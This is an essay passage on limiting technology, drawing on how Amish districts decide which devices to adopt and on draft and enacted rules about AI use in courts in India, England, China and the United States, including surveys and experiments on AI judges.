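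When a restraint begins may matter more than the type of technology. Restraints on recombinant DNA, GM crops, embryo editing and supersonic flight began before most people had any use for the technology. New Orleans banned facial recognition after its police had used it for years, and the ban failed. A ban on chatbots would resemble the New Orleans case, because students and lawyers already use them. Few courts, however, have let software decide sentences. Grace's examples are therefore more encouraging for reserving sentencing for human judges now than for taking chatbots away from people who rely on them.

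A ban that only partly works can still be worth having. Grace criticizes treating a regulation as worthless because it does not stop everything. If a school ban halves the number of essays that ten-year-olds write with AI, the children get far more practice in writing. The same success rate would be much harder to defend in a criminal court, where software would still judge half of the defendants it would have judged without a ban.

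## The Amish and other communities that set their own pace

The moratoria on supersonic flight and genetically modified crops each held back one technology across a whole country or more. The Amish, a Christian group with roots in the Anabaptist movement of sixteenth-century Europe, instead let each small congregation decide for itself about each new technology. They have done this for more than a century.

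In October 2026 Bill Gates, the cofounder of Microsoft, said that people could decide to live "like the Amish" with AI. They would use it for some things but leave childcare, cooking, art and sports to humans, even if machines did them better. TMZ's headline, *Bill Gates Predicts Some People Will Reject A.I. for Amish Lifestyle* (2026), presented this as rejecting AI. Gates's description is closer to how the Amish live, since they accept some technologies and refuse others.

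### How the Amish choose

The Amish readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment, according to Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013). They reject television and adapt many other things to their own purposes. Miller (2011), in *Technological Prudence*, describes Nathan Yoder, a Maryland farmer who has no car, computer or cell phone but owns a tractor. He shares a telephone two minutes' walk from his house with two other families. Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* (2013) describes a Pennsylvania family whose buggy has battery-powered windshield wipers.

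Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that Amish churches' main worry about technology is its power to make people independent of one another. That is why a man may ride in a car but not own one. If he hires a driver, he still depends on somebody else, whereas with his own car he could leave whenever he liked.

Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, argues in a 2007 article that the Amish also use technology for a second purpose, to stay visibly different from their "English" neighbors, according to a summary on the website Peaceful Societies. The horse and buggy serves both purposes because it limits everyone to 10 or 12 miles an hour and makes its driver recognizable as Amish. The second purpose has no real parallel in the argument about AI, since nobody wants judges to avoid chatbots in order to look distinctive.

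The rules also depend on place. Nolt writes that most Amish schools have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump for water. Homes may have somewhat more technology, and barns and shops more still. At a distant building site, a contractor may use power tools that his church would forbid in a shop beside his house. The Amish therefore shield some parts of life much more than others, and they are strictest in their children's schools.

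The Amish control many machines by controlling the power supply. Most groups refuse electricity from the public grid, and many workshops run on compressed air from a diesel engine instead. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, describes on his site, The Technium, how Amish tinkerers replace the electric motor in a blender with an air-powered one. Wetmore quotes a minister who said that nobody had yet found a way to run a television on an air compressor. Some districts now allow inverters, which supply ordinary current for devices such as adding machines. But the same current could run a television, so these districts need a rule to keep out devices that compressed air could not power.

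### How a district decides

A church district generally has 20 to 40 households and makes its own rules. Most of the rules are unwritten. Together they form the *Ordnung*, which members promise to obey for life when they join the church. A new technology usually goes through four stages:

1. Somebody tries it. In Kelly's account, which Newport, in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, retells, the community's keenest tinkerer asks the bishops for permission and usually gets it.
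2. Neighbors and church leaders watch how it affects the community. They also watch the rest of America. The Amish "basically use us as an experiment", according to CSPO's *We’re becoming a bit more Amish*.
3. Members discuss it, mostly informally, and take account of what nearby districts think.
4. The district permits it, forbids it, or permits it only in a modified form or a particular place. Members review the Ordnung twice a year, before communion, and every baptized man and woman has an equal vote.

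Nolt explains that the bishop cannot decide for the district, but he manages the agenda. He can slow a change by putting off the vote, or help it along by ignoring it. The burden of proof is always on those who want the change. One Amish business owner in WFDD's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* follows the advice not to be the first or the last in the neighborhood to adopt a new technology.

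Humanitas' *The Amish are pro-technology* includes Kelly's account, in which the Amish test new things under close observation and refuse more than they adopt. Researchers describe a less orderly process. Nolt writes that some members push the limits for months or years before anyone tells them to stop, and that the formal review mostly reaffirms old customs. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Lindsay Ems writes that during three years in Amish communities she repeatedly met people who owned a cell phone although their church forbade it. A minister named Noah had a smartphone and a Facebook account.

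Ems found that families and churches talk such choices over without writing them into the Ordnung, and she does not think these people are exploiting loopholes. Her account seems to fit Noah, who asked others to hold him accountable. But nobody can hold a member accountable for a phone they don't know about, and an outsider would struggle to tell a secret phone from a case like Noah's.

### The telephone, from 1910 to the smartphone

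The telephone shows how long this process can take. Local promoters founded and developed fourteen telephone companies in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, between 1898 and 1912 (Zimmerman Umble, 2003, *Sinful Network or Divine Service*). Some Amish families had telephones on shared party lines. In one Old Order Amish man's version of what followed, which appears in Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*, a couple of women were gossiping around 1910 about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard them. She took the matter to the church, and the bishops and ministers decided that if people were going to use telephones that way, they had better not have them.

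Most households disconnected their phones, but some refused. The Amish remember the telephone as a main cause of the split that followed, in which the church lost a fifth of its members. The people who left put more weight on their objection to shunning, the practice of avoiding people the church has expelled. The nearby Old Order Mennonites, a related group, compromised. In 1907 their bishop, Jonas Martin, barred the clergy from having telephones but let other members keep them, because an elderly deacon had begged him not to split the church.

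Gossip wasn't the only Amish objection to the telephone. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, whom Peaceful Societies (2007) cites, says the Amish see a telephone in the home as an interruption to family life and a symbol of worldliness, though they don't consider using one immoral. The telephone also removes the body language and silences of face-to-face conversation and gives people less reason to visit one another.

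The ban on phones in the home has stayed in the Lancaster Ordnung ever since, according to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*, but phone use outside the home has changed a lot. Families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes, and business owners later moved phones closer to their shops. In the early 1990s, Amish builders began to carry cell phones because the new housing developments where they worked had no landlines yet. Nolt thinks these phones might have gained general acceptance if they had remained simple, but they came to include texting, cameras and the internet.

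In 2014, Amish parents in Lancaster asked a businessman to talk to their teenagers. He had given up his cell phone, and Nolt reports that he argued people cannot make consistently good choices alone, and that an internet phone makes each choice private and invisible. Wetmore's account in CSPO is blunter: "It's hard to follow the rules when you can't be caught breaking them."

Some communities responded by building or choosing a phone that is harder to hide. In a settlement that Ems studied, about 100 construction crews left each day and needed to make calls. Members developed the "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the cellular network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. Nolt found districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where people had replaced their cell phones with a wireless box and an old-fashioned cordless handset.

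| Arrangement | What it allows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Party line in the home, before 1910 | Calls at any hour | Neighbors may be listening |
| Shared booth at the end of a lane | Calls when necessary | People have to walk there and take turns |
| Phone in or near a shop | Regular business calls | It stays out of the house, and some owners answer only at set times |
| Black-box phone | Calls from a vehicle | It is bulky, the crew shares it, others can hear, and it has no texts or internet |
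| Wireless box and cordless phone | Calls from a desk or a job site | It has no texts, video or data, and is hard to hide |
| Smartphone | Calls, texts, video and the internet, anywhere | Mostly the owner's self-control |

Most of these arrangements allow phone calls but remove something else, usually privacy or convenience. Allen Hoover, a Mennonite, took the same approach in 2005 when he created a "plain computer" that handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no internet connection, sound, photographs or games. A school that wants AI only for translation could likewise buy a program that does nothing else, if enough schools wanted one for somebody to make it.

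### ChatGPT in Holmes County

In *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), the journalist Erik German describes how one Amish family, the Wengerds of Holmes County, Ohio, uses AI. Their church forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and internet access through a religious filter. The Wengerds and other local men use chatbots mainly for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* reports that Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication company has about 30 employees, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

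The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 38,800, that would be fewer than 2,000 people. German's stories come largely from one extended family of early adopters, so they are weak evidence of how most Amish districts will decide.

The Amish still show what a boundary between work and home does. John Wengerd, 19, says he can't lie in bed for half an hour asking a chatbot questions because he doesn't have one at home. He rides a horse or feeds the chickens instead. Many people outside Amish country have tried to set themselves a limit like this and failed.

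But AI also got past the boundary. Lewis Wengerd, 21, whose church had banned smartphones, had to research an excavating machine and had no computer at hand. He used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, a number where a synthetic voice answers questions. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* points out that he used a device from the 2000s and a type of phone number from the 1960s to reach the technology of the 2020s.

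The other case involved Daniel Wengerd, a minister who had taken part in his congregation's decisions about technology. He asked ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, Mary Ellen. She was touched, but she could tell it did not sound like him. Even if a computer stays in the office, people can bring what it writes into their marriages.

Rules about devices work best when each device does one thing. The shared phone at the end of a lane can now also reach a chatbot, so a district that wanted to keep AI out of family life would need a rule about what members use the phone for. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on home telephones, because neighbors can see a telephone wire running into a house but can't see whether a chatbot drafted a letter.

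### Growth, and who the figures leave out

In June 2026 about 421,200 Amish lived in North America, in 3,285 church districts, according to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) from Elizabethtown College's Young Center. The population had grown 32 percent since 2017. Very few outsiders join. The population grows because Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of those children join the church as young adults.

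Limits on technology have clearly not caused the Amish to die out. But the figures make those limits look somewhat more durable than they are, because they count only groups that travel by horse and buggy. They exclude the Beachy Amish, who adopted cars. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) reports that several new church factions have formed in Lancaster County, and that any that take up motor vehicles would drop out of the count. Congregations that abandon the best-known Amish limit are therefore left out of the figures instead of being counted as failures of the system.

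High retention doesn't prove contentment either, because leaving can be hard. Members who break their baptismal vow can face excommunication and shunning, which Ems says can be devastating. Young people who leave before baptism haven't made the vow, but they usually have only eight years of schooling.

### Wisconsin v. Yoder and the interests of children

That schooling was the subject of a Supreme Court case. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. In the late 1960s it prosecuted three fathers, from Amish and closely related Mennonite churches, who had kept their children home after eighth grade. A court fined them five dollars each.

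In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled on grounds of religious freedom for Amish parents who had kept their children out of high school. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that high school would take teenagers away from the community, physically and emotionally, just when they were learning its work and way of life. The state argued that children who later left would be unprepared for the world outside. Burger considered this speculative, because the children were learning practical skills at home and one or two more years of school would make little difference.

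The ruling is narrow because it depended on the long history of the Amish as a religious community and on their record of supporting themselves. Burger added that a personal and philosophical rejection of modern society, such as Henry David Thoreau's at Walden Pond, would not qualify. Parents with secular reasons for raising their children without AI would therefore get little help from the ruling.

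Justice William O. Douglas wrote a partial dissent because the Court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's and mostly left out the children's. Only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her views. Douglas wanted the courts to hear from the others, since a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut, and leaving school early could permanently close off those careers.

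A good test for any shield around children, based on his objection, is how much it limits their later choices. New York's pause does well on this test because a fourteen-year-old who has never used a chatbot can learn to use one in weeks. Someone who left school at fourteen needs years to catch up, and by then may have a family to support.

### What a modern state could copy

In *Learning from the Amish* (2023), the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse argues that technology is never politically neutral, and that regulating it should be about as central to mainstream politics as it is to Amish life. A country could take this advice without banning anything. Risse draws on Marxist thinkers, who have long asked how technology shapes societies, and argues that followers of the liberal philosopher John Rawls also have good reason to ask.

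Ethan Zuckerman, who studies the internet, makes a more personal case in Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024). He gave NotebookLM, a Google program, a long article that his laboratory had written. It summarized the article well, drew only on the documents he supplied and indicated when they did not contain an answer. Zuckerman was uneasy because it worked. He reasons that he ought to use the program if a scholar's job is to produce as much knowledge as possible, but scholars also teach students to read closely and connect ideas, and students who rely on the program may never learn to do so. He wants academics to have an "Amish-inspired conversation" about whether the changes are worth it.

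Risse and Zuckerman both borrow the question the Amish ask, but the Amish way of answering it is much harder to borrow. A programmer quoted by the software developer Simon Willison intends to be "AI Amish", by which he means living as people did in 1980, not 1780. This may suit him very well, but the Amish decide collectively, and he has no church district to watch him or hold him to his decision.

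A modern state has the opposite problem, since it is far too big. Everyone in an Amish district of 30 households soon knows who has a new phone, whereas New York's pause covers nearly 600,000 students. A city could let each school decide, which would make each group closer in size to an Amish district, but the parents at one school still wouldn't share a faith. The Amish largely agree on what technology should be for before they discuss any particular device. Two parents in New York might agree that an AI tutor makes children more independent of their teacher but disagree about whether that is good.

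A large community may still be able to limit its use of technology. Israel has more than a million Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews, most of them in cities. In the 2000s a rabbinical committee persuaded phone companies to offer "kosher" phones without internet access or text messages. The phones have recognizable numbers, so other people can tell which kind a family uses, and some schools refuse children whose parents own an unapproved smartphone. People who need the internet for work can use filtered devices. Like the black-box phone, these rules are meant to make a private choice visible. But here the penalty can fall on a child, and rabbis set the terms without anything like the vote in an Amish district.

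Shunning gives the Ordnung, the Amish code of conduct, much of its force. It works because members depend on the community for friends, work and marriage partners. A democratic government could not decently copy such a penalty. The closest modern equivalent is probably a profession, whose members can lose their license.

Amish dissenters can also leave, as a fifth of the Lancaster church did around 1910. They may find a district with looser rules or join a group that drives cars. Leaving is painful, but because dissenters can do it, the people who remain mostly accept the limits. A family that dislikes its school district's AI policy can sometimes move to another district, but a defendant can't choose a court based on its AI policy.

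The Amish rely on people who don't live as they do. They sell to outside customers, go to ordinary hospitals and, as pacifists, leave their defense to others. They also learn about new technologies from neighbors who adopt them first. A whole country that practiced the same restraint would lose far more, because nobody would be left to develop the medicines or try out the smartphones. This is a strong objection to applying Amish rules to an entire nation, but a much weaker objection to keeping AI out of a few domains, because a primary school without chatbots can still send a sick child to a hospital that uses AI.

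### Places set apart

Other proposals would set aside places where change is slower. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that people suffer when too much changes too quickly. He proposed "enclaves of the past", communities that deliberately limit novelty and choice, where anyone could live for weeks or years to escape the pressure. Amish villages were one of his models. He wanted the rest of society to subsidize the enclaves as a kind of insurance. If a new food additive turned out to poison everyone who ate it, for example, people in the enclaves would still be healthy enough to help society recover.

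The insurance works only if the enclaves are separate. An enclave that gets its food, medicine or electricity from companies that run on AI would fail if those companies did. Toffler's plan also protects only people who move to an enclave, so it does little for someone who wants to stay in her own town and have a human judge hear her case.

Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reports Gates' idea of "Human Reserved" jobs, which society would leave to people even when machines could do them. He compares them loosely to nature reserves.

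The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a form of separation that needs no territory. He worries that competition pushes people to adopt whatever beliefs and tools help them win, and leaves them little chance to work out what they want. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. They could stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt economic development as well as any fighting, because growth could give one of them an advantage later. Christiano doubts that anyone can count on such a pause. Instead, Alice and Bob could each have AI systems earn money and protect them while they take their time to deliberate. Once they had decided what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the influence the systems had gained.

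Here AI itself would shield people's deliberation from competition, by competing on their behalf. This requires AI systems that are capable and loyal to their owners, and even then it may be hard to separate deliberation from competition. Most of us deliberate by talking to other people, which is also how people manipulate one another. Christiano admits that competition checks bad thinking, and that he finds losing that check scary.

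The computer scientist Wei Dai pressed Christiano on this. Dai suspects that good habits of reasoning spread partly because societies that had them outcompeted others, and that standards could drift or decline without competition. Christiano expects people to recover from most of their mistakes. The Amish, whom the United States protects from military competition and to some extent from economic competition, have kept their values fairly steady. But they did so by requiring every change to be justified, and Christiano wants people to be free to change their minds.

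The most ambitious plan of this kind is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 that the project offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the growth in robots and computing power at fourfold a year.

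By 2036 the world has three kinds of territory. The industrial zones contain enormous mines and factories full of robots, with no people. "Arcologies" are huge new residential towers surrounded by nature. The other 99 percent of the world consists of historic and nature preserves, where cities such as Paris and New York look much as they did in 2025.

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay on LessWrong, asks how this could come about. By its count, nature reserves cover about 18 percent of the globe today, and governments are struggling to reach 30 percent by 2030. The plan does not specify who would look after the rest. If people drifted away to the arcologies, roofs would collapse and paths would grow over, because old buildings and parks need constant work. If governments planned the preserves instead, someone would have to decide whose neighborhood became a factory and what would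 happen to residents who refused to leave. Leaving the choice to the market would probably preserve the richest places. AI could not easily take over the upkeep, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and unwritten.

Some readers thought the essay overstated the difficulty. One replied that even an early superintelligence would need at most 1 percent of the planet's surface, so land would not become scarce. Another pointed out that zoning already keeps building in most inhabited areas so slow that they are preserves of a sort compared with the new zones. If so, the plan would need far less new conservation than 99 percent suggests. Somebody would still have to choose the other 1 percent, and the people who live there now could reasonably ask who gave that person the authority.

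Preserving a place also doesn't necessarily preserve the way people live in it. Zoning can keep a factory out of a neighborhood, but it can't stop the software people use there from changing. Paris could look exactly as it did in 2025 even if a program graded every essay in its schools.

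## Courts

A committee of India's Supreme Court wants the country's courts to presume in favor of using AI, whereas an Amish church expects anyone who wants a new technology to justify it. Under the committee's draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, published on June 3, 2026, courts should look for chances to use AI and must give written reasons for refusing a system. But the draft also lists bans that nobody, including the Chief Justice, could relax.

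The full text of the draft rules accompanies the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), which moved the deadline for public comments from June 20 to July 15. The rules would cover every court and tribunal in the country, but the chief justice of each High Court would decide when they take effect in that court and the courts below it. In late November the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft.

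Indian judges have reasons to both want and fear AI. The National Judicial Data Grid, an official online count, showed more than 50 million pending cases in 2025, or more than 2,000 for each of the country's roughly 20,000 trial judges. But AI tools have invented court rulings, some of which have influenced real judgments, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026).

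### What the Indian draft permits and forbids

Courts could use AI, with written approval and human supervision, to schedule hearings, prioritize cases, transcribe proceedings, translate documents, find precedents and summarize files. They could also use it to explain court procedure through chatbots and to remove names from judgments before publication. Other uses would need separate approval.

The absolute bans include:

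- reaching a judgment, an order or a finding of fact or law through an algorithm alone
- letting AI adjudicate or sentence without a human in the loop
- risk scoring for any purpose, including bail, the chance of reoffending and the credibility of witnesses
- predicting the future behavior of parties, defendants, witnesses or lawyers
- using a secret or unexplainable system where it may materially affect someone's rights or liberty

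Despite the bans on using AI to decide cases or sentence people, a program could still recommend a verdict or a prison term, as long as the judge treated the output as advice and evaluated the question independently. The Pioneer therefore goes too far in describing these uses as strictly forbidden. Another clause bars courts from using AI to predict the outcome of a dispute, which is hard to distinguish from recommending a verdict.

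The ban on risk scoring is much stronger. Many American courts consult a score that estimates whether a defendant will flee or reoffend, but the judge can ignore it. India's draft would ban such scores even if they were accurate and the judge made the final decision. This ban would shield courts from the technology, while much of the rest of the draft resembles ordinary safety regulation.

Under the disclosure rules, a court would have to tell the parties when AI materially assists with managing their case or analyzing documents in a way that may affect the proceedings. Lawyers and litigants who used AI to prepare a document, a pleading or evidence would have to file a certificate, and the judge could ask which system they used and how they checked its work. Nobody could blame the AI for an invented precedent, and judges could not use its errors to excuse a bad decision.

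Some of the draft's safeguards have gaps. Officials would have to check AI output before using it, but the official responsible could skip the check by recording a reason. Courts would audit their systems every year, but only in-house. No outside auditor could see the source code or data, so the public would have to take the court's word for how well its software works. In its comments on the draft, an association of Supreme Court lawyers urged caution about deploying AI, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

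### One criminal case under the draft

Suppose the police charge Asha, a shop worker, with stealing from her employer, and she waits in jail for her trial. AI could be used at almost every stage of her case.

| Stage | What AI may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Look for missing documents | Supervise and verify the work |
| Scheduling | Rank the case by priority and suggest a date | Take responsibility for the system |
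| Bail | Summarize the papers, but not score the risk that Asha will flee | Decide whether to release her |
| Testimony | Transcribe and translate it, but not rate a witness's honesty | Certify the transcript and check the translation |
| Legal argument | Help the lawyers prepare their documents | Disclose the use of AI and answer for any errors |
| Verdict | Find precedents and, as advice only, address the question of guilt | Evaluate the evidence and decide |
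| Sentence | Suggest a term, but not by predicting Asha's behavior | Choose the sentence |
| Publication | Remove names and translate the judgment | Check the translation |

Scheduling could matter greatly to Asha, even though it looks like office work. If a program puts her case near the bottom of the list, she may spend months longer in jail without any judge having decided that she should. The draft would require the court to tell her about the program if it could affect her proceedings, and would prohibit the court from using a program that can't be explained. It would not require a judge to do the ranking.

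The ban on predicting behavior would be hard to maintain at sentencing. A court's software might recommend two years because judges gave two years in similar cases. Those judges may have given longer terms to people they expected to reoffend, so software that imitates them could reintroduce such predictions without displaying a risk score.

If the court used a banned score, Asha or her lawyer could apply to that court for a remedy, but she would first have to find out that the score had been used. A public register of the court's systems might help, but it would not show what the judge had read in her case.

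### Where other courts draw the line

On October 9, 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in which it promises to adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. This protects more of the judge's thinking than India's draft does, because a judge who adopted a program's analysis could break the English rule even if she made the final choice herself. Whether she broke it would depend on what counts as displacing her reasoning, and that displacement is very hard for anyone else to observe.

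English judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use in judicial work, and have no equivalent of India's exception for recorded reasons. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that they may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom and have web access turned off. The courts have run pilots on tasks such as summarizing documents and building chronologies, and measured how much human checking the results needed. They are adopting AI in stages while reserving decisions for judges. The pilots can show whether a summary is reliable, but the judges have not made their role in deciding cases depend on the results.

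Courts are under political pressure to adopt AI faster. The justice minister Sarah Sackman has argued against a two-tier system in which London's big law firms use the latest AI while the courts remain "stuck in the analogue age" (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). Meanwhile, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, wants people to declare the use of AI in witness statements and expert reports (Legal Futures, 2026, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*). A witness statement is supposed to contain what the witness remembers, so even a well-written AI draft can reduce the statement's value as evidence.

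China, like India, reserves the decision for judges while pushing courts to use AI for nearly everything else. In December 2022, its Supreme People's Court ruled out letting AI replace judges, however far the technology advances, and allowed judges to use AI output only for reference. The same document called for courts to build extensive AI systems by 2025.

In the United States, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel made one of the clearest rules after an incident at an employment hearing in East St. Louis, Illinois, in November 2026. She noticed that the plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, typed on his phone after each question and then read out an answer. He first said he was writing notes into a system that pulled up his record. According to *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026), he kept using the chatbot even after she told him to argue the case himself.

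In her order of November 30, Rosenstengel wrote that he was "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that she did not punish him and that he maintained he had used AI responsibly. Instead, she changed her guidelines to "reflect what it previously thought went without saying" (*US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Neither lawyers nor people representing themselves may use AI while presenting an argument or during trial.

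The rule is easier to enforce than most, because the judge can see someone reading from a phone. It does not stop a lawyer from preparing with AI the night before, and it does not mention judges or their clerks. Applewhite could have learned the case file and answered from memory, but a worker who cannot afford a lawyer may be unable to answer a judge's question about a precedent without AI. Sir Colin Birss, the English judge who issued the position statement, has acknowledged that AI can open up access to justice, according to Rose.

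A New York bill, S.10741, would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on invented legal authority, with or without AI. Judges could still use AI, despite the title of the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). The concern about invented authority is reasonable, since two federal judges had approved inaccurate orders that their staff drafted with AI. Lawyers have made the same kind of mistake far more often. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* cites a database of more than 1,394 cases worldwide in which AI produced fabricated content in legal filings. But because the bill only targets fabrication, it would allow AI to write every court opinion in the state as long as it invented no precedents.

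| Rule | Whom it restricts | What it reserves or forbids | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian draft | Courts, with disclosure duties for lawyers and litigants | Reserves the final decision; forbids risk scores | Draft |
| English position statement | Judges and court officials | Reserves the decision, and the reasoning behind it | In effect |
| Chinese court opinion | Courts | Reserves the decision | In effect since 2022 |
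| Rosenstengel's guidelines | Lawyers and people representing themselves | Forbid AI during argument and trial | In effect in her courtroom |
| New York S.10741 | State judges | Forbids reliance on invented authority | Bill |

Private arbitration leaves more room for AI because the parties can agree on who will settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. It analyzes the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator must review before issuing. Arbitrus, a private company's system, decides the dispute itself. The better-known reports that Estonia planned to have a robot judge decide small claims are false. They appeared in the press in 2019, and the country's justice ministry later denied them.

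Arbitration differs from a criminal trial because the parties consent to it. Two construction companies can choose a fast AI arbitrator and accept its mistakes as a business risk, but a criminal defendant never agreed to the method that decides whether she goes to prison. Consent is weaker when a company puts AI arbitration in the small print of a contract that its customers cannot negotiate.

### How many American judges use AI

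Rules on judges' use of AI matter because some judges already use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the study population. Of the 112 who replied, about 62 percent had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily.

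The judges most often reported using AI for legal research (30 percent), followed by document review (15.5 percent). About a third of the judges allowed or encouraged AI in their chambers, 20.4 percent formally forbade it, 17.6 percent discouraged it without a ban, and 24.1 percent had no official policy. The title of Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* overstates these findings, since many of the judges who had used AI did so rarely.

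The survey has some value, but its 22 percent response rate limits the conclusions. If the 112 judges who responded were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, and the true share who had used AI would probably lie between 53 and 71 percent. But the judges chose whether to answer, and the margin of error does not account for that. Those who liked AI may have been more eager to reply, or those who used it may have preferred not to admit it.

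About 69 of the judges who replied had used AI. The share in the whole sample would be 14 percent if none of the 390 judges who did not reply had used it, and 91 percent if all of them had. Both extremes are implausible, but if the judges who did not reply were half as likely to have used AI as those who replied, the share would be about 38 percent, and the finding that most judges have used AI would be wrong.

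The survey shows that dozens of federal judges had used AI in their work by the end of 2025, and that their chambers followed very different rules. Only six appeals judges replied, so it provides almost no evidence about appeals judges as a group. The survey is also a year old, and judges may not know how their clerks use AI.

The judges' written comments show why even using AI for legal research is contentious. One judge had heard from a colleague about an AI transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. Better software could solve that problem. Another judge worried that easy answers would stop judges and clerks from developing their own judgment, and a third pointed out that undergraduates in 2025 will be law clerks by 2030. Most court rules treat legal research as an acceptable assistive use, but young lawyers also learn to reason about a case by doing that research.

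### Experiments with AI judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case, a task 31 US federal judges had done in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the case file made the defendant seem sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The four resulting versions of the case let them measure the effect of each change separately.

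Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy did not. The reverse was true of the human judges. They tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a human judge, but none worked. They called it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules and ignores everything else.

Whether that makes GPT-4o a better or worse judge depends on what people want from judges. The defendant's personality was legally irrelevant to the appeal, so many lawyers would regard the human judges' behavior as a failure. Others would see a willingness to soften the law, which is valuable when a rule produces a cruel result. But the human judges hardly mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, according to Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran the original experiment. If the judges were showing mercy, they did not say so, so nobody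 could have challenged it on appeal.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with a newer model, GPT-5. This time they compared it with 61 federal judges on which state's law should apply after a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

The gap is striking, but the task suited the AI. The researchers had prepared a short, well-organized file with a correct answer, and the task did not require deciding whether witnesses were lying. The judges were also working without their clerks on a case with no consequences. Some legal standards deliberately leave room for discretion, so a judge who uses it differently from the researchers has not necessarily made a mistake.

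Other research casts doubt on AI's consistency. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation varied considerably with the wording of the prompt and the model used. If a court used AI, somebody would have to choose the model and the wording, and that person could influence thousands of cases without hearing any of them.

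The models in all these experiments are now old, and their successors are much stronger. AI can already apply the law accurately to well-defined questions, so it would be unwise to defend human judges on the grounds that it cannot.

### Whether a human should always decide

The most practical argument for having humans decide cases is accountability. If a judge ignores the evidence, a higher court can reverse her, a disciplinary body can investigate her, and in serious cases she can lose her office. A court can switch off a bad program, but that does not make anyone answer for the people it wrongly convicted. The Indian draft deals with this by making the officer who uses AI fully responsible for the result. This is fair only if she has enough time to check the AI's work, and a judge with 2,000 pending cases may be blamed for decisions she had no real chance to make.

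Judges also have to give reasons, so that the losing side can understand the decision and appeal. AI can write clear reasons in seconds, but they may not reflect how it reached its answer. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment suggests that the same is true of people. Both kinds of reasons are still useful, because an appeals court can check whether they support the result. The duty to give reasons is therefore a weaker argument for human judges than it seems.

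The right to be heard is harder to transfer to a machine, because people want to address someone who understands what losing a child or a home would mean and who has the authority to change her mind. A program does hear everyone in one sense, since it can process every page of a file that a tired judge might skim. Some people might give up a human listener for a faster answer, but others would feel that the state had punished them without listening, even if the verdict was right. Another argument for keeping human judges is that judges should be vulnerable to the decisions they make.

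The main objection to shielding courts from AI is that human courts often deny justice too. In a 2007 study, *Refugee Roulette*, Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compared American immigration judges who heard similar asylum claims. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of asylum with one judge and an 88 percent chance with another.

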